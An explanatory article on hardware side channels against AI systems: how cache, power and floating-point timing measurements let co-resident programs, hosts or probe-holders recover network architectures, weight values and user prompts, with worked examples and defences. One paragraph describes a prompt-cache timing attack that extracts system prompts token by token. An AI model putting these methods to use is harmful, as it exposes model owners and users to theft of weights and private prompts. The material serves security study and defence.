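# How Hardware Side Channels Leak Secrets from AI Systems

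## How computation reveals its data to other users of the hardware

A side channel is an observable effect of a computation, such as its timing, cache use or electromagnetic emissions, that reveals data meant to stay hidden. An observer reads a clock, a power meter or the state of a component shared with the victim, and infers the protected data from that reading without accessing it directly.

Most of the techniques come from research on cryptography. In *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009) recovered the full key of an encrypted Linux disk partition with a program that had no special rights. The program triggered 800 writes to the partition and took measurements for 65 milliseconds, and the analysis then took 3 seconds. The operating system's protections worked as designed, so the program could not read the memory that held the key. It only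 timed reads of its own memory.

AI systems hold more kinds of secrets than a cipher does. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, most of which multiply the incoming numbers by a large grid of learned numbers, called weights. The weights and the architecture (the number, types and sizes of the layers) belong to whoever trained the network, and both are expensive to develop. In a language model, the secrets also include the user's prompt and the model's answer, which software handles as sequences of tokens, which are words or word fragments represented as integers. Another secret is training-set membership, which is whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was among the examples the network learned from, and leaking it can harm someone who has never used the system.

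A cryptographic key is short and has a fixed length, whereas a network may have billions of weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of the field by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), notes that leakage can also differ a good deal from layer to layer. A complete copy of a large model's weights is therefore much harder to obtain than a key. With a prompt, however, an observer who learns only the subject may already have learned what the user wanted to hide.

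### Where the leaks come from

Suppose a program takes one path if a secret bit is 1 and another if it is 0. *SeMPE* (2020), a proposal for a processor that removes such leaks, lists several ways this branch can reveal the bit. The two paths may take different amounts of time, make different numbers of cache accesses or access different addresses. They also leave different records in the branch predictor, the circuit that tracks which way recent branches went so that the processor can start early on the likely path.

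The textbook case is RSA, an encryption scheme that raises a number to a secret power. The simple method goes through the exponent bit by bit, squaring the running result each time and also multiplying when the bit is 1. So anyone who can time the individual steps can read off the private key, as Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* (2022) explains.

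Memory addresses also leak information. When a program fetches entry number *s* from a table, the address it reads depends on *s*, and the processor's caches can make that address visible to others. Some instructions also take longer on some numbers than on others. *Constant-Time Code* (Pornin, 2025) gives integer division as the typical example, and cryptographic programmers avoid it for that reason.

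Contention lets an observer learn about a victim's computation by timing their own program rather than the victim's. Two programs on one processor compete for shared units, including the branch predictor, the table of recent address translations and the execution ports through which instructions reach the arithmetic circuits. If the observer's multiplications suddenly slow down, the other program is probably multiplying too.

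A circuit's power use and emissions depend on its data because transistors draw current and radiate when they switch, and the number that switch depends on the values being processed. Processors also adjust their clock frequency to the power they draw, so a difference in power can cause a difference in speed that ordinary software can measure. For this reason, the programmers' guide *I'm writing software. What can I do to protect against timing attacks?* recommends keeping the processor frequency constant, in addition to writing code whose cycle count doesn't depend on secrets.

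### Caches, and two ways to read them

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor core. Most processors have two or three levels of cache. Each innermost cache serves one core, and all the cores on the chip share the last-level cache. Data moves in fixed blocks called cache lines, which are 64 bytes on common processors, so reading one byte also loads the rest of its line. Tromer and colleagues reported that a read on 2009 processors took about 0.3 nanoseconds from the innermost cache and 50 to 150 nanoseconds from main memory. Any program with a precise clock can measure that difference.

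In this example, the victim has a table of four rows, each 64 bytes long, so that each row fills one cache line. The victim holds a secret number *s* between 0 and 3, here 2, and reads row *s*. A read takes 40 cycles (ticks of the processor's clock) if the row is in the cache and 280 if it must come from main memory.

Flush+Reload works when the observer and the victim share the memory that holds the table. Operating systems routinely create such sharing by keeping one copy of a program library in memory for every program that needs it. The attack works even though no program can alter the shared copy for the others.

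1. Flush: evict the four lines from every level of the cache, with an instruction that the processor offers to all programs.
2. Wait while the victim runs.
3. Reload: read all four rows and time each read.

Rows 0, 1 and 3 take 280 cycles. Row 2 takes 40 because the victim's read brought it back into the cache, so the observer now knows *s*.

Real measurements are nearly as clean. Yarom and Falkner (2013), in *Flush+Reload*, used the method on the RSA code of a widely used encryption program. By observing a single signature or decryption, they recovered on average 96.7% of the secret key's bits from a victim in a separate virtual machine. On their Intel desktop, virtually every read from the innermost cache took 44 cycles and over 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290, so they could set a threshold at 120 cycles and sort almost every reading correctly. Even on otherwise idle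 laboratory machines like theirs, the method makes some errors. If the victim reads the data while the observer is reloading it, the observer misses the read. Waiting longer between reloads makes such misses rarer, but the observer then can't distinguish several reads by the victim from one. Processors also fetch some lines before any program requests them, and the observer can mistake these fetches for reads by the victim.

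Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. It relies on a restriction in how caches store data: each line of memory can go into only one small group of places, called a set. If a line holds *B* bytes and the cache has *S* sets, the line that starts at address *a* belongs to set ⌊*a*/*B*⌋ mod *S*. In a 32-kilobyte cache with 64-byte lines and eight places per set there are 64 sets, so any two addresses 4,096 bytes apart compete for the same one. An observer can therefore pick addresses in their own memory that collide with the victim's table. They then

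1. prime the cache, by filling the relevant sets with their own data;
2. wait while the victim runs;
3. probe, by reading their own data again and timing each set.

The toy cache has two places per set, and the four rows of the table fall into four different sets. Probing an undisturbed set takes 40 + 40 = 80 cycles. If the victim's row has pushed out one of the observer's lines, probing the set takes 40 + 280 = 320 cycles.

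| Row of the table | Flush+Reload: time to reload the row | Prime+Probe: time to probe the matching set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 cycles | 80 cycles |
| 1 | 280 cycles | 80 cycles |
| 2 (the victim's) | 40 cycles | 320 cycles |
| 3 | 280 cycles | 80 cycles |

A fast reload indicates that the victim used the row, but in Prime+Probe a slow probe does. Prime+Probe is also noisier, because all reads from the same set look alike, whether they come from the victim or the operating system. Tromer and colleagues had to subtract each set's average time before a pattern appeared. In the same test, they needed 300 encryptions to find a key on an Athlon 64 and 16,000 on a Pentium 4E.

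Both methods normally reveal only which cache line the victim used. If the toy table had packed four rows into each line, the observer would have learned only which group of four rows the victim used. A table that spans four lines still leaks two bits per lookup. Intel gives this figure for the substitution table of AES, a standard cipher, which spans four lines. Over many encryptions, an observer can combine these leaks to recover the whole key.

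Attackers can also combine these methods. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) attacked a language model's software by using Flush+Reload on shared library code to learn when a lookup was taking place, and Prime+Probe on the victim's private data to learn which entry the lookup touched.

### Who can observe

An attack is hard to evaluate without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do, what they want and which attacks are out of scope. Four types of observer recur in work on AI systems, presented here in rough order of power. Three are co-resident, meaning they run on the same physical hardware as the victim. All four record a trace, which is a series of measurements taken while the victim runs.

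An unprivileged process is a program without administrator rights, such as a desktop application or a plug-in for a code editor, but it can still flush cache lines, read a precise clock and choose which core it runs on. The choice of core matters because simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets two programs run on one core at once and share its innermost caches. SMT is commonly switched on in consumer machines, and few owners will switch it off because doing so reduces performance by 25% to 35%, according to figures cited by Weiss and colleagues. In a cloud, an attacker can instead use a rented virtual machine on the same host.

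Another GPU tenant has no more rights than that, but shares a different chip. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in large networks, and cloud operators may rent one GPU to several customers at a time, who either take turns on it or each get a part of it. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes one way to divide a GPU, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG), which gives each customer separate compute cores, memory and cache. When customers take turns, delays at the switches between them can leak information. Mohammadi and colleagues report on an attack called Leaky DNN, which used these delays to recover the dimensions of a network's layers.

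A malicious hypervisor, the host software that runs and schedules virtual machines, is a far stronger attacker than an unprivileged process. It can ordinarily read whatever its guests keep in memory without a side channel. It needs one when the target is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the host operator cannot read it, or an enclave, which gives similar protection to part of a single program. Even then, the host decides when the protected program runs, when it pauses and where its memory lies. *Privado* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) describes how an operating system can limit an enclave to a single page of memory, typically 4,096 bytes, so that every move to another page raises a fault, which the operating system handles and can record. This gives the host an ordered list of the pages touched, with less noise than an unprivileged process would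 see.

The last observer is a person with a probe or an antenna. They need no account or software on the machine, and encrypted memory does not stop them from measuring the chip that decrypts the data. Because they must get close to the hardware, they are a serious threat to smart cameras, drones, vehicles and sensors, which strangers can often reach, but a lesser threat to a guarded data centre. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) applies this approach to language models on local devices, targeting output tokens and user prompts.

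Two other leaks are often called side channels, although they require no access to the hardware. The first is in prompt caches. Many language-model services store intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt opens the same way, so that the answer starts sooner. If different users share that cache, a user can send guesses and learn from the delay whether someone else has sent the same words. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used this method to recover system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) token by token, with 89.0% accuracy and about 111 queries per token. The second leak is in network traffic. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size or timing, and a service that streams its answer sends packets as the model produces tokens. *Whisper Leak*, whose abstract is reproduced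 in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (February 2026), inferred the topic of a prompt from such traffic across 28 models. Its attack often scored above 98% on a measure where 100% is perfect, and none of the three countermeasures it tested gave complete protection. Fixing either leak is up to the people who design the service, whatever chips it runs on.

### The constant-time rule

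Cryptographers' standard defence against timing attacks by co-resident programs is constant-time code, whose branches, memory addresses and instruction timings do not depend on secret data. Intel's version requires the running time, the sequence of instructions and the sequence of data addresses to be independent of secret values. The name is misleading, as Pornin concedes, because the code may take longer to process a long message than a short one, provided the length is public. The related term "data-oblivious" covers only memory, and describes a program whose access pattern is the same, or indistinguishable, for every secret input.

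Applied to the toy table, the rule looks like this:

```
Leaking lookup

    row = table[s]

Safe lookup

    row = 0
    for i = 0, 1, 2, 3:
        mask = all ones if i equals s, otherwise all zeros
        row  = row OR (table[i] AND mask)
```

The safe version reads all four rows in the same order every time, and the mask then discards every row except *s*. Whatever *s* is, an observer using Flush+Reload now finds four fast rows, and one using Prime+Probe finds four disturbed sets. This version needs four reads instead of one, and the number of reads grows with the length of the table.

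If the line that computes the mask is written as a plain comparison, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) may turn it into a branch on the secret, which the rule forbids. *Eliminating Timing Side-channels. A Tutorial* therefore uses a special comparison function in its version of this lookup. Programmers also write the comparison as arithmetic to hide it from the compiler, but Pornin doubts that this will keep working. His example is a function from BearSSL, a cryptographic library, that copies data only if a secret condition holds and hides the condition in a series of bit operations. This worked when the library appeared, around 2015, but a recent version of the Clang compiler recognised the bit operations as a test for zero and replaced them with an ordinary branch. Pornin does not regard this as a defect in Clang, since compilers are meant to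 find faster equivalents. Intel advises checking the machine code itself, in the environment where it will run.

The rule also covers only a program's timing and memory accesses. A program can follow it fully while its power use still varies with the secret, so the rule is at best a partial defence against an attacker with a probe.

### Dense arithmetic and data-dependent work

Neural networks start from a better position than most software, because their main operation satisfies the part of the rule about addresses without anyone having planned it. A layer that multiplies an input *x* by a grid of weights *W* computes each output as

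*y*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *W*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ.

In a dense multiplication, the program works through every *i* and every term of the sum in a fixed order. Whether *x* is (0, 5, 0, 3) or (7, 5, 2, 3), it reads the same weights from the same addresses and performs four multiplications per output, so an observer of the addresses learns nothing about the user's input. The observer may still learn the shape of a layer, though not the values in it, because the number of steps depends on the dimensions of *W*. This protection covers only addresses, since the power each multiplication draws depends on the numbers being multiplied, and on some processors the time it takes does too.

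A small departure from this regularity can expose the data. Between their multiplications, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Torch software library implemented it as a branch that overwrites a number only if it is at or below the threshold. Grover and colleagues tested what an untrusted host could learn from those branches when the network ran inside an enclave and the user's image arrived encrypted, so that the host saw neither the image nor the network's weights. They ran their own images through the network, recorded which branches it took, and trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the network's answer from the pattern. The classifier identified the class of the user's image in 97% of cases for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs, compared with 99% and 79% for the networks themselves.

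That leak is easy to repair by replacing the branches with a conditional-move instruction, which does the same work whether or not the condition holds. Grover and colleagues did this for 11 networks, which increased running time by an average of 17.18%. Their threat model excludes timing and treats the architecture as public, so they claim only that the repair protects the user's image from an observer of memory accesses.

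Other data-dependent behavior is harder to remove because designers added it to save work. Every language model begins by looking up each prompt token's row in the embedding table. Some systems skip multiplications by zero. With the input (0, 5, 0, 3), such a system performs two multiplications per output and may leave half the weights unread, so its speed and the memory addresses it reads show where the zeros were. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a timing attack that used this shortcut to predict a network's classifications, and *SparSEEty* (2026) extracts tokens from language-model servers that exploit sparsity, the presence of many zeros or negligible values. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and the choice depends on the token. Networks with early exits return an answer from an intermediate layer when an input seems easy, so the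 running time shows how many layers the input went through.

Each of these designs runs faster by doing less work for some inputs than for others, so an observer who can see how much work the system did, or where, learns something about the input. Pornin points out that shortcuts that depend on the data are a main source of speed in computing generally, and that protecting against timing attacks means giving them up.

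## Recovering a network's architecture from matrix multiplication

The amount of work in a dense matrix multiplication depends on the sizes of the matrices, though the order of memory accesses does not depend on the numbers in them. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) used this dependence on size in *Cache Telepathy* to work out most of the architecture of two image classifiers. They first released the work in 2018 and describe it as the first cache attack on modern neural networks running on general-purpose processors.

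The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same processor chip as the victim, for example by uploading code to a cloud machine-learning service as a customer. They can query the network as any user can, but start with no knowledge of its architecture, weights or training data. The attacker does know which software library performs the victim's arithmetic, and can study it beforehand. This is a modest assumption, since most machine-learning software relies on the same few libraries.

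### How a library splits a multiplication into blocks

Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix *A*, with *m* rows and *k* columns, by a matrix *B*, with *k* rows and *n* columns. Large matrices do not fit in the cache, so libraries cut them into blocks that do, copy each block into a buffer and multiply block by block. OpenBLAS, a widely used open-source library, does this in three nested loops. With blocks of *P* × *Q* numbers from *A* and *Q* × *R* from *B*, the loops make

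⌈*m*/*P*⌉, ⌈*k*/*Q*⌉ and ⌈*n*/*R*⌉ passes,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The block sizes are constants in the public source code. On the machine that Yan and colleagues used, they were 512, 256 and 16,384.

One function copies blocks of *A* and another copies blocks of *B*. The attacker checks one cache line of code in each function every 2,000 cycles to learn when the victim calls them. The attacker can then infer the number of passes through each loop from the pattern of calls, without observing the matrices themselves.

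In a small example, the blocks are 100 numbers long in every direction, *A* has 340 rows and 250 columns, and *B* has 250 rows and 480 columns. The outer loop moves across the columns of *B* in five passes. In each outer pass, the middle loop moves along the shared dimension *k* in three passes, for a total of 15 middle passes. In each middle pass, the library copies one block of *B* in strips of ten columns and works down the rows of *A* in four inner passes. An observer therefore records 15 bursts of strip-copying, with four copies from *A* around each burst.

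The observer can separate the outer passes from the middle ones because OpenBLAS splits any leftover work equally between the last two passes of a loop. It handles the 480 columns as 100, 100, 100, 90 and 90, so each of the last six bursts contains nine strips instead of ten. Those six bursts belong to two outer passes. Each outer pass therefore contains three bursts, and 15 bursts make five outer passes.

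The counts alone leave a million possible combinations of *m*, *k* and *n*, because each dimension could have any of 100 values. The lengths of the final passes narrow this down. The library handles the 340 rows as 100, 100, 70 and 70, so the last inner pass takes about 70% as long as a full one, and the observer can calculate

*m* ≈ (4 − 2) × 100 + 2 × 0.70 × 100 = 340.

| Dimension | Passes counted | Values that fit the count | Further measurement | Estimate |
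|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | 4 | 301 to 400 | the last pass takes 70% of the full time | 340 |
| *k* | 3 | 201 to 300 | the last pass takes 75% of the full time | 250 |
| *n* | 5 | 401 to 500 | the last two passes copy 9 strips instead of 10 | 480 |

The estimate of *n* can be slightly too high, because the last strip in a pass may be only partly full. The problem is more serious when *m* or *k* is no more than twice the block size, because the attacker then has no full pass to compare with a shorter one and learns only a range. For one layer in the real tests, *m* was 784, and the attacker could only place it between 524 and 1,536.

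### From matrix sizes to layers

In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. The weight matrix has one row for each input and one column for each output, and the library performs one matrix multiplication per layer. An attacker can therefore count the multiplications to find the number of layers, and use the matrix dimensions to find each layer's width.

Image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. A common implementation turns this into a matrix multiplication by flattening each filter into a row of one matrix and each patch of the image into a column of the other. The first matrix then has as many rows as there are filters, and it has *D* × *r*² columns, where *r* is the width of a filter and *D* is the number of channels, or filtered versions of the image, that the previous layer produced.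 If the previous layer produced 64 channels and the first matrix has 576 columns, then *r* = √(576/64) = 3.

Because the filter width *r* must be a whole number, the attacker can often determine a dimension even when the measurement gives only a range. In one layer, Yan and colleagues measured a shared dimension between 68 and 384, with about 118 channels coming from the previous layer. A filter one unit wide would need a shared dimension of about 118, which is within the range, while a filter two units wide would need about 472, which is too large.

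Some networks also contain shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The addition takes time, so the pause before the next multiplication is longer than expected from the matrix sizes. Only outputs of equal size can be added, which helps the attacker find where the shortcut began. This worked in the test network's larger modules, but the pauses were too short to be informative where the matrices were small. Even a perfectly clean trace leaves some ambiguities. For example, a network can shrink an image by pooling neighbouring values or by moving its filters in larger steps, and both produce the same matrix sizes.

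### How far the search narrowed

Yan and colleagues tested two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on a four-core Intel workstation. The attacker and the victim ran on different cores and shared only the last-level cache. The victim used either OpenBLAS or Intel's closed-source Math Kernel Library (MKL). The researchers worked out MKL's block sizes by enlarging a matrix until the number of passes went up by one.

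| Cache attack and library | VGG-16: candidates left | ResNet-50: candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| No side channel | over 5.4 × 10¹² | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Flush+Reload, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload, MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe, MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The initial number of candidate architectures depends heavily on how one counts. Yan and colleagues allowed 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter widths, or 352 options for each convolutional layer. VGG-16 repeats five distinct layers, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², candidates. The 2018 version of *Cache Telepathy* counted all 16 layers separately and began with about 4 × 10³⁵ candidates, but it also ended with 16 candidates. The number of candidates left is therefore a better measure of the attack than the size of the reduction.

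The attacker still has to train a network with each candidate architecture and compare the networks' accuracy to find the right one. Yan and colleagues estimate that with OpenBLAS this would cost about $2,000 for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50, assuming each network takes two days to train on a GPU that costs $3 an hour. With MKL and Flush+Reload, the search for ResNet-50 would cost more than $884,000.

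Prime+Probe against MKL was the least successful combination, but it may be close to what an attacker would face in a commercial cloud. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that most cloud providers have disabled the memory sharing that Flush+Reload needs. MKL also handles small matrices in a single loop without copying them into buffers, and Prime+Probe, the noisier attack, could not follow that loop. This special case accounts for most of the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ remaining candidates. Excluding the last of ResNet-50's four modules leaves 41,472.

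Constant-time code would not by itself prevent this attack, because programmers normally treat the size of a matrix as public. Removing the blocks would hide the pass counts but make multiplication prohibitively slow. Yan and colleagues favour dividing the last-level cache between programs, which some Intel processors support. They expect this kind of defence to reduce performance moderately, but did not measure the reduction.

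### Inferring layers from power readings

*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) recovered architectures without using the cache, by reading an energy meter built into the processor. Intel and AMD processors report their energy use to software through an interface called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), which operators use for power management. Linux restricted these readings to administrators after earlier research showed that they leak secrets, but Gao and colleagues found that a program inside a Docker container could still read them. Containers are isolated software packages that share one operating system, and cloud providers use them to host models for different customers. The readings were also available inside at least one type of virtual machine rented from Amazon.

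The meter gave only about 1,000 readings a second, compared with the cache attack's 1.5 million checks a second (one every 2,000 cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor), so DeepTheft could not count individual blocks. Gao and colleagues instead trained neural networks to recognise layers from their energy use. One network divides the trace into segments and labels each with a type of layer, and others estimate properties such as filter width. To estimate the number of filters, the researchers relied on a layer's energy use being roughly proportional to the amount of arithmetic it required. Multiplying the two matrices takes *m* × *k* × *n* individual multiplications, so an attacker who can estimate that total and two of the dimensions can calculate the third.

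They trained the system on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures and tested it on 5,760 traces from 1,152 new architectures. It needed one trace per victim. The recovered layer sequences scored 99.75% on a measure based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn them into the true sequences. The recovered properties of individual layers scored 99.60% on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. In the same setting, an earlier method designed for antenna signals scored 41% lower on the layer sequences.

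DeepTheft's scores are higher than any in *Cache Telepathy*, but its training architectures came from widely used families of networks, so the scores are only weak evidence of how well the method would work on an unfamiliar design. *Cache Telepathy* needs no training examples because it calculates dimensions from the library's loops, although it too assumes conventional choices, such as filter counts in multiples of 64. DeepTheft's energy readings are also less selective than monitoring a cache line. Intel's interface reports energy for all the cores together or for the whole chip, so another busy program would add its consumption to the trace.

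Gao and colleagues reported the container problem to Docker in July 2023, and Docker's security team acknowledged it and planned a fix. The fix would still leave the signal in the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary programs could read on a standard Linux server. The same learning method performed about as well with that data.

### What an architecture is worth

Developers may train many networks to find a good architecture, and a competitor who copies the result avoids that work. Knowing the architecture also makes other attacks easier. An attacker can imitate a network by training a substitute on its answers to chosen inputs, which works best if the substitute has the same architecture. An attacker who wants to know whether a record was in the training set can train their own networks with the victim's architecture, learn how those networks respond to examples they were and weren't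 trained on, and look for the same pattern in the victim. Yan and colleagues argue that having many candidate architectures to try makes both attacks more work, and that candidates far from the true architecture make the membership test less accurate.

Most of this value disappears when the design is published. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were both public, so an attacker who suspected that a service used one of them could have tried it without measuring anything. The service's choice of design may still be secret, but an attacker can learn it by matching a trace against a list of known models. This technique, called fingerprinting, requires much less detail than reconstructing every layer. The newer *PAGE404* (2026) applies it to GPUs, identifying language models across GPU partitions from delays in moving memory. Chips on which the processor and GPU share memory offer another route. *SLAC* (2026)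 showed that a program on an Apple processor can observe GPU work through a cache that the two share.

Fingerprinting can still help an attacker. If a service runs a model with public weights, someone who identifies it can download a copy and look for weaknesses in private. A full reconstruction matters most when a company has developed an unusual architecture and kept it secret, but neither *Cache Telepathy* nor *DeepTheft* tested such a case.

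Even a perfect reconstruction of the architecture doesn't reveal the weights, because the pattern of matrix multiplication calls doesn't depend on the values in the matrices. In one convolutional layer with 512 filters, each 3 × 3 and covering 512 channels, 512 × 512 × 9 = 2,359,296 weights would remain unknown. Training a substitute on the victim network's outputs produces a network that behaves similarly, but its weights will generally be different.

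Gao and colleagues therefore call their attack a stepping stone to stealing weights. *EZClone* (2023), another study of architecture theft, notes that methods for extracting weights typically assume the attacker already has the architecture. Recovering weights through a side channel requires a measurement that changes with the weights' values.

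## Weight values revealed by zeros and very small numbers

Multiplying by 0.3 usually takes the same time and memory accesses as multiplying by 0.7, but these measurements reveal information about the numbers when the hardware treats certain values as special cases. Some hardware skips zeros to save work, and some processors slow down sharply on numbers too small for their normal format. An attacker who can choose a network's inputs can vary one of them until the special case appears or disappears, then calculate which weight would cause the change at that input value. Depending on the hardware, this reveals a weight's exact value, its ratio to another number, or only whether it is zero.

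### Counting the zeros an accelerator leaves out

Because ReLU turns every negative number into zero, a layer's output often contains many zeros. Some accelerators (chips designed for neural networks) write only the non-zero outputs to memory, a technique called dynamic zero pruning. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed that this leaks information about the weights even if the accelerator encrypts its data, because encryption hides the outputs' values but not how many are written. Their attacker feeds chosen inputs to the network and watches the traffic between the accelerator and its separate memory chips, but needs to see only the writes to attack the weights.

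Take a single neuron, the unit that computes one of a layer's outputs. It multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w*, adds a constant *b* called the bias, and applies ReLU:

*y* = ReLU(*wx* + *b*).

Suppose that *w* = −0.4 and *b* = 0.1, and that the attacker knows neither.

| Input *x* | *wx* + *b* | Output *y* | Does the accelerator write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | yes |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | yes |
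| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.30 | −0.02 | 0 | no |

The attacker sees only the last column. By repeatedly halving the interval in which the writes stop, they can locate the change to within a thousandth in ten queries. At that point *wx* + *b* = 0, so

*b*/*w* = −*x* = −0.25.

The direction of the change also reveals the signs of *w* and *b*. The output disappears as *x* grows, so *w* must be negative and *b* positive. But if a neuron had *w* = −0.8 and *b* = 0.2, its output would disappear at the same input, and more queries of this kind could not distinguish the two neurons.

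If a neuron has several inputs, the attacker repeats the search for each one while holding the others at zero. If the second input makes the output disappear at 0.5, then *b*/*w*₂ = −0.5, and the first weight is twice the second. All the weights of a neuron share one bias, so the attacker learns every weight except for one common scale factor. Each of the 96 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. A full set of ratios would reduce 34,848 unknown weights to 96 unknown factors.

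An attacker may not need those factors. Doubling a neuron's weights and bias doubles its output, and halving the next layer's weights on that output cancels the change. The attacker could therefore pick any scale for the first layer and train the remaining layers to fit the victim's answers. The ratios don't reveal the exact weights, but they could provide much of what an attacker needs to build a working imitation.

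The hardest part of the attack is getting the measurements. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, point out that Hua and colleagues used a hardware Trojan, a circuit added to the chip for the purpose, to measure the memory traffic. Hua and colleagues tested the wider attack, which also recovers the architecture, on AlexNet and a smaller classifier called SqueezeNet. Their work is good evidence that the traffic carries the information, but weaker evidence that an outsider could collect it. According to Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, someone who can probe the connection between the accelerator and its memory can see the address of each transfer and whether it is a read or a write. Some GPUs have their memory in the same package as the processor, which rules out this kind of probing.

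Zero pruning can also expose information about a network's users. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) inferred a network's output from the memory accesses that pruning produced.

### Hiding the number of zeros

The direct defence is to disable skipping and write every output, zeros included. Memory traffic then no longer depends on how many outputs are zero, but the accelerator loses the savings from skipping them. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) describes an accelerator designed to keep most of those savings. It compresses and encrypts each block of data, packs the blocks into fixed-size bins, pads any partly full bin, and always reads or writes a whole bin. An observer can count the 60-kilobyte bins but can't normally tell when a single output has become zero.

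SparseLock is designed mainly to stop HuffDuff, an attack that recovers the architecture of networks whose developers have removed unimportant weights. The attacker sends a series of images, each blank except for one pixel, and moves that pixel inward from the edge. Near the edge, fewer positions of a filter cover the pixel, so the number of non-zero outputs changes as the pixel moves. The distance at which the number stops changing reveals the filter's width. HuffDuff narrowed the search for two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, to between 40 and 70 candidates. SparseLock increased the search again to more than 10⁹⁶ candidates for each.

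In simulations, the protected accelerator ran 1.7 times as fast as an unprotected baseline, because compression left it with less data to move. With compression but no protection, the accelerator ran 2.5 times as fast as the baseline and memory traffic fell by a factor of 2.5, so the security features reduced the attainable speed by about a third. They also needed about 0.05 square millimetres of chip area, most of it for encryption. Shrivastava and Sarangi tested the design against attacks on the architecture but not against the recovery of weight ratios. Fixed bins should also make this recovery much harder. But the number of bins still depends on the total size of the compressed data, so an attacker who could fill a bin to the point of overflowing might detect a small change.

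In 2025, Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning, a defence that randomly skips unimportant weights in the first layer each time the network runs. It was meant to make the weights exponentially harder to recover, but *Double Strike* (2026) broke it within a year.

### Slow arithmetic on very small numbers

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, as a number multiplied by a power of two. In the common 32-bit version, the exponent reaches its lower limit at 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers, called subnormals, fill the gap between that limit and zero at reduced precision. They occur so rarely that many processors have no dedicated circuit for them and use a slower internal routine instead. In *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing*, Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2015) used this delay to steal pixels from a web browser. Gongye, Fei and Wahl (2020)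 later used it to attack neural networks in *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels*.

On their Intel desktop processor, a normal multiplication took 10 cycles. If one of the factors or the product was subnormal, it usually took 124. The attacker multiplies an unknown weight *w* by smaller and smaller inputs until the product drops below 2⁻¹²⁶ and the multiplication slows down. If this happens at an input *a*, then

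|*w*| ≈ 2⁻¹²⁶/*a*.

The earlier zero-pruning attack gives only a ratio because its threshold depends on the unknown bias. Here the threshold is a published constant of the number format, so the attack gives the size of the weight itself.

Gongye and colleagues assume that the attacker can time only a whole layer, not its individual neurons. Suppose that three neurons apply weights of size 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 to the same input and that all other inputs are zero. As the input shrinks, the smallest weight produces a subnormal first, followed by the other two in order of size. Each multiplication that produces a subnormal adds 114 cycles to the layer's time.

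| Input *a* | Slow multiplications | Extra time for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| above 2.35 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0 | 0 cycles |
| 1.18 × 10⁻³⁶ to 2.35 × 10⁻³⁶ | 1 | 114 cycles |
| 0.59 × 10⁻³⁶ to 1.18 × 10⁻³⁶ | 2 | 228 cycles |
| below 0.59 × 10⁻³⁶ | 3 | 342 cycles |

The positions of the three steps give the sizes of the three weights, but not which neuron each belongs to. To test whether two weights belong to the same neuron, the attacker turns on a second input and picks input values that would make the two weights' products nearly cancel when added. If the weights do share a neuron, the sum is subnormal and the addition is slow. Reversing the sign of the second input makes the products reinforce each other, and the delay disappears. So if the layer's time changes when the sign is reversed, the weights belong to the same neuron, and the slower case shows whether their signs match.

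The attacker can learn no more than this from timing alone. To find the actual signs and the biases, Gongye and colleagues also use the network's final answers, looking for the inputs at which ReLU starts to block a neuron's output. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate inputs that feed chosen values to the second, and continue layer by layer.

The test network classified handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 50 neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of 42,200 weights and 110 biases. Recovering the network took less than an hour. The parameters recovered for the first layer were within about 0.2% of the true values on average, and the copy classified 96.04% of test images correctly, the same as the original. When the researchers stopped the search early, leaving an average error of 16% in those parameters, the copy classified 91.93% correctly.

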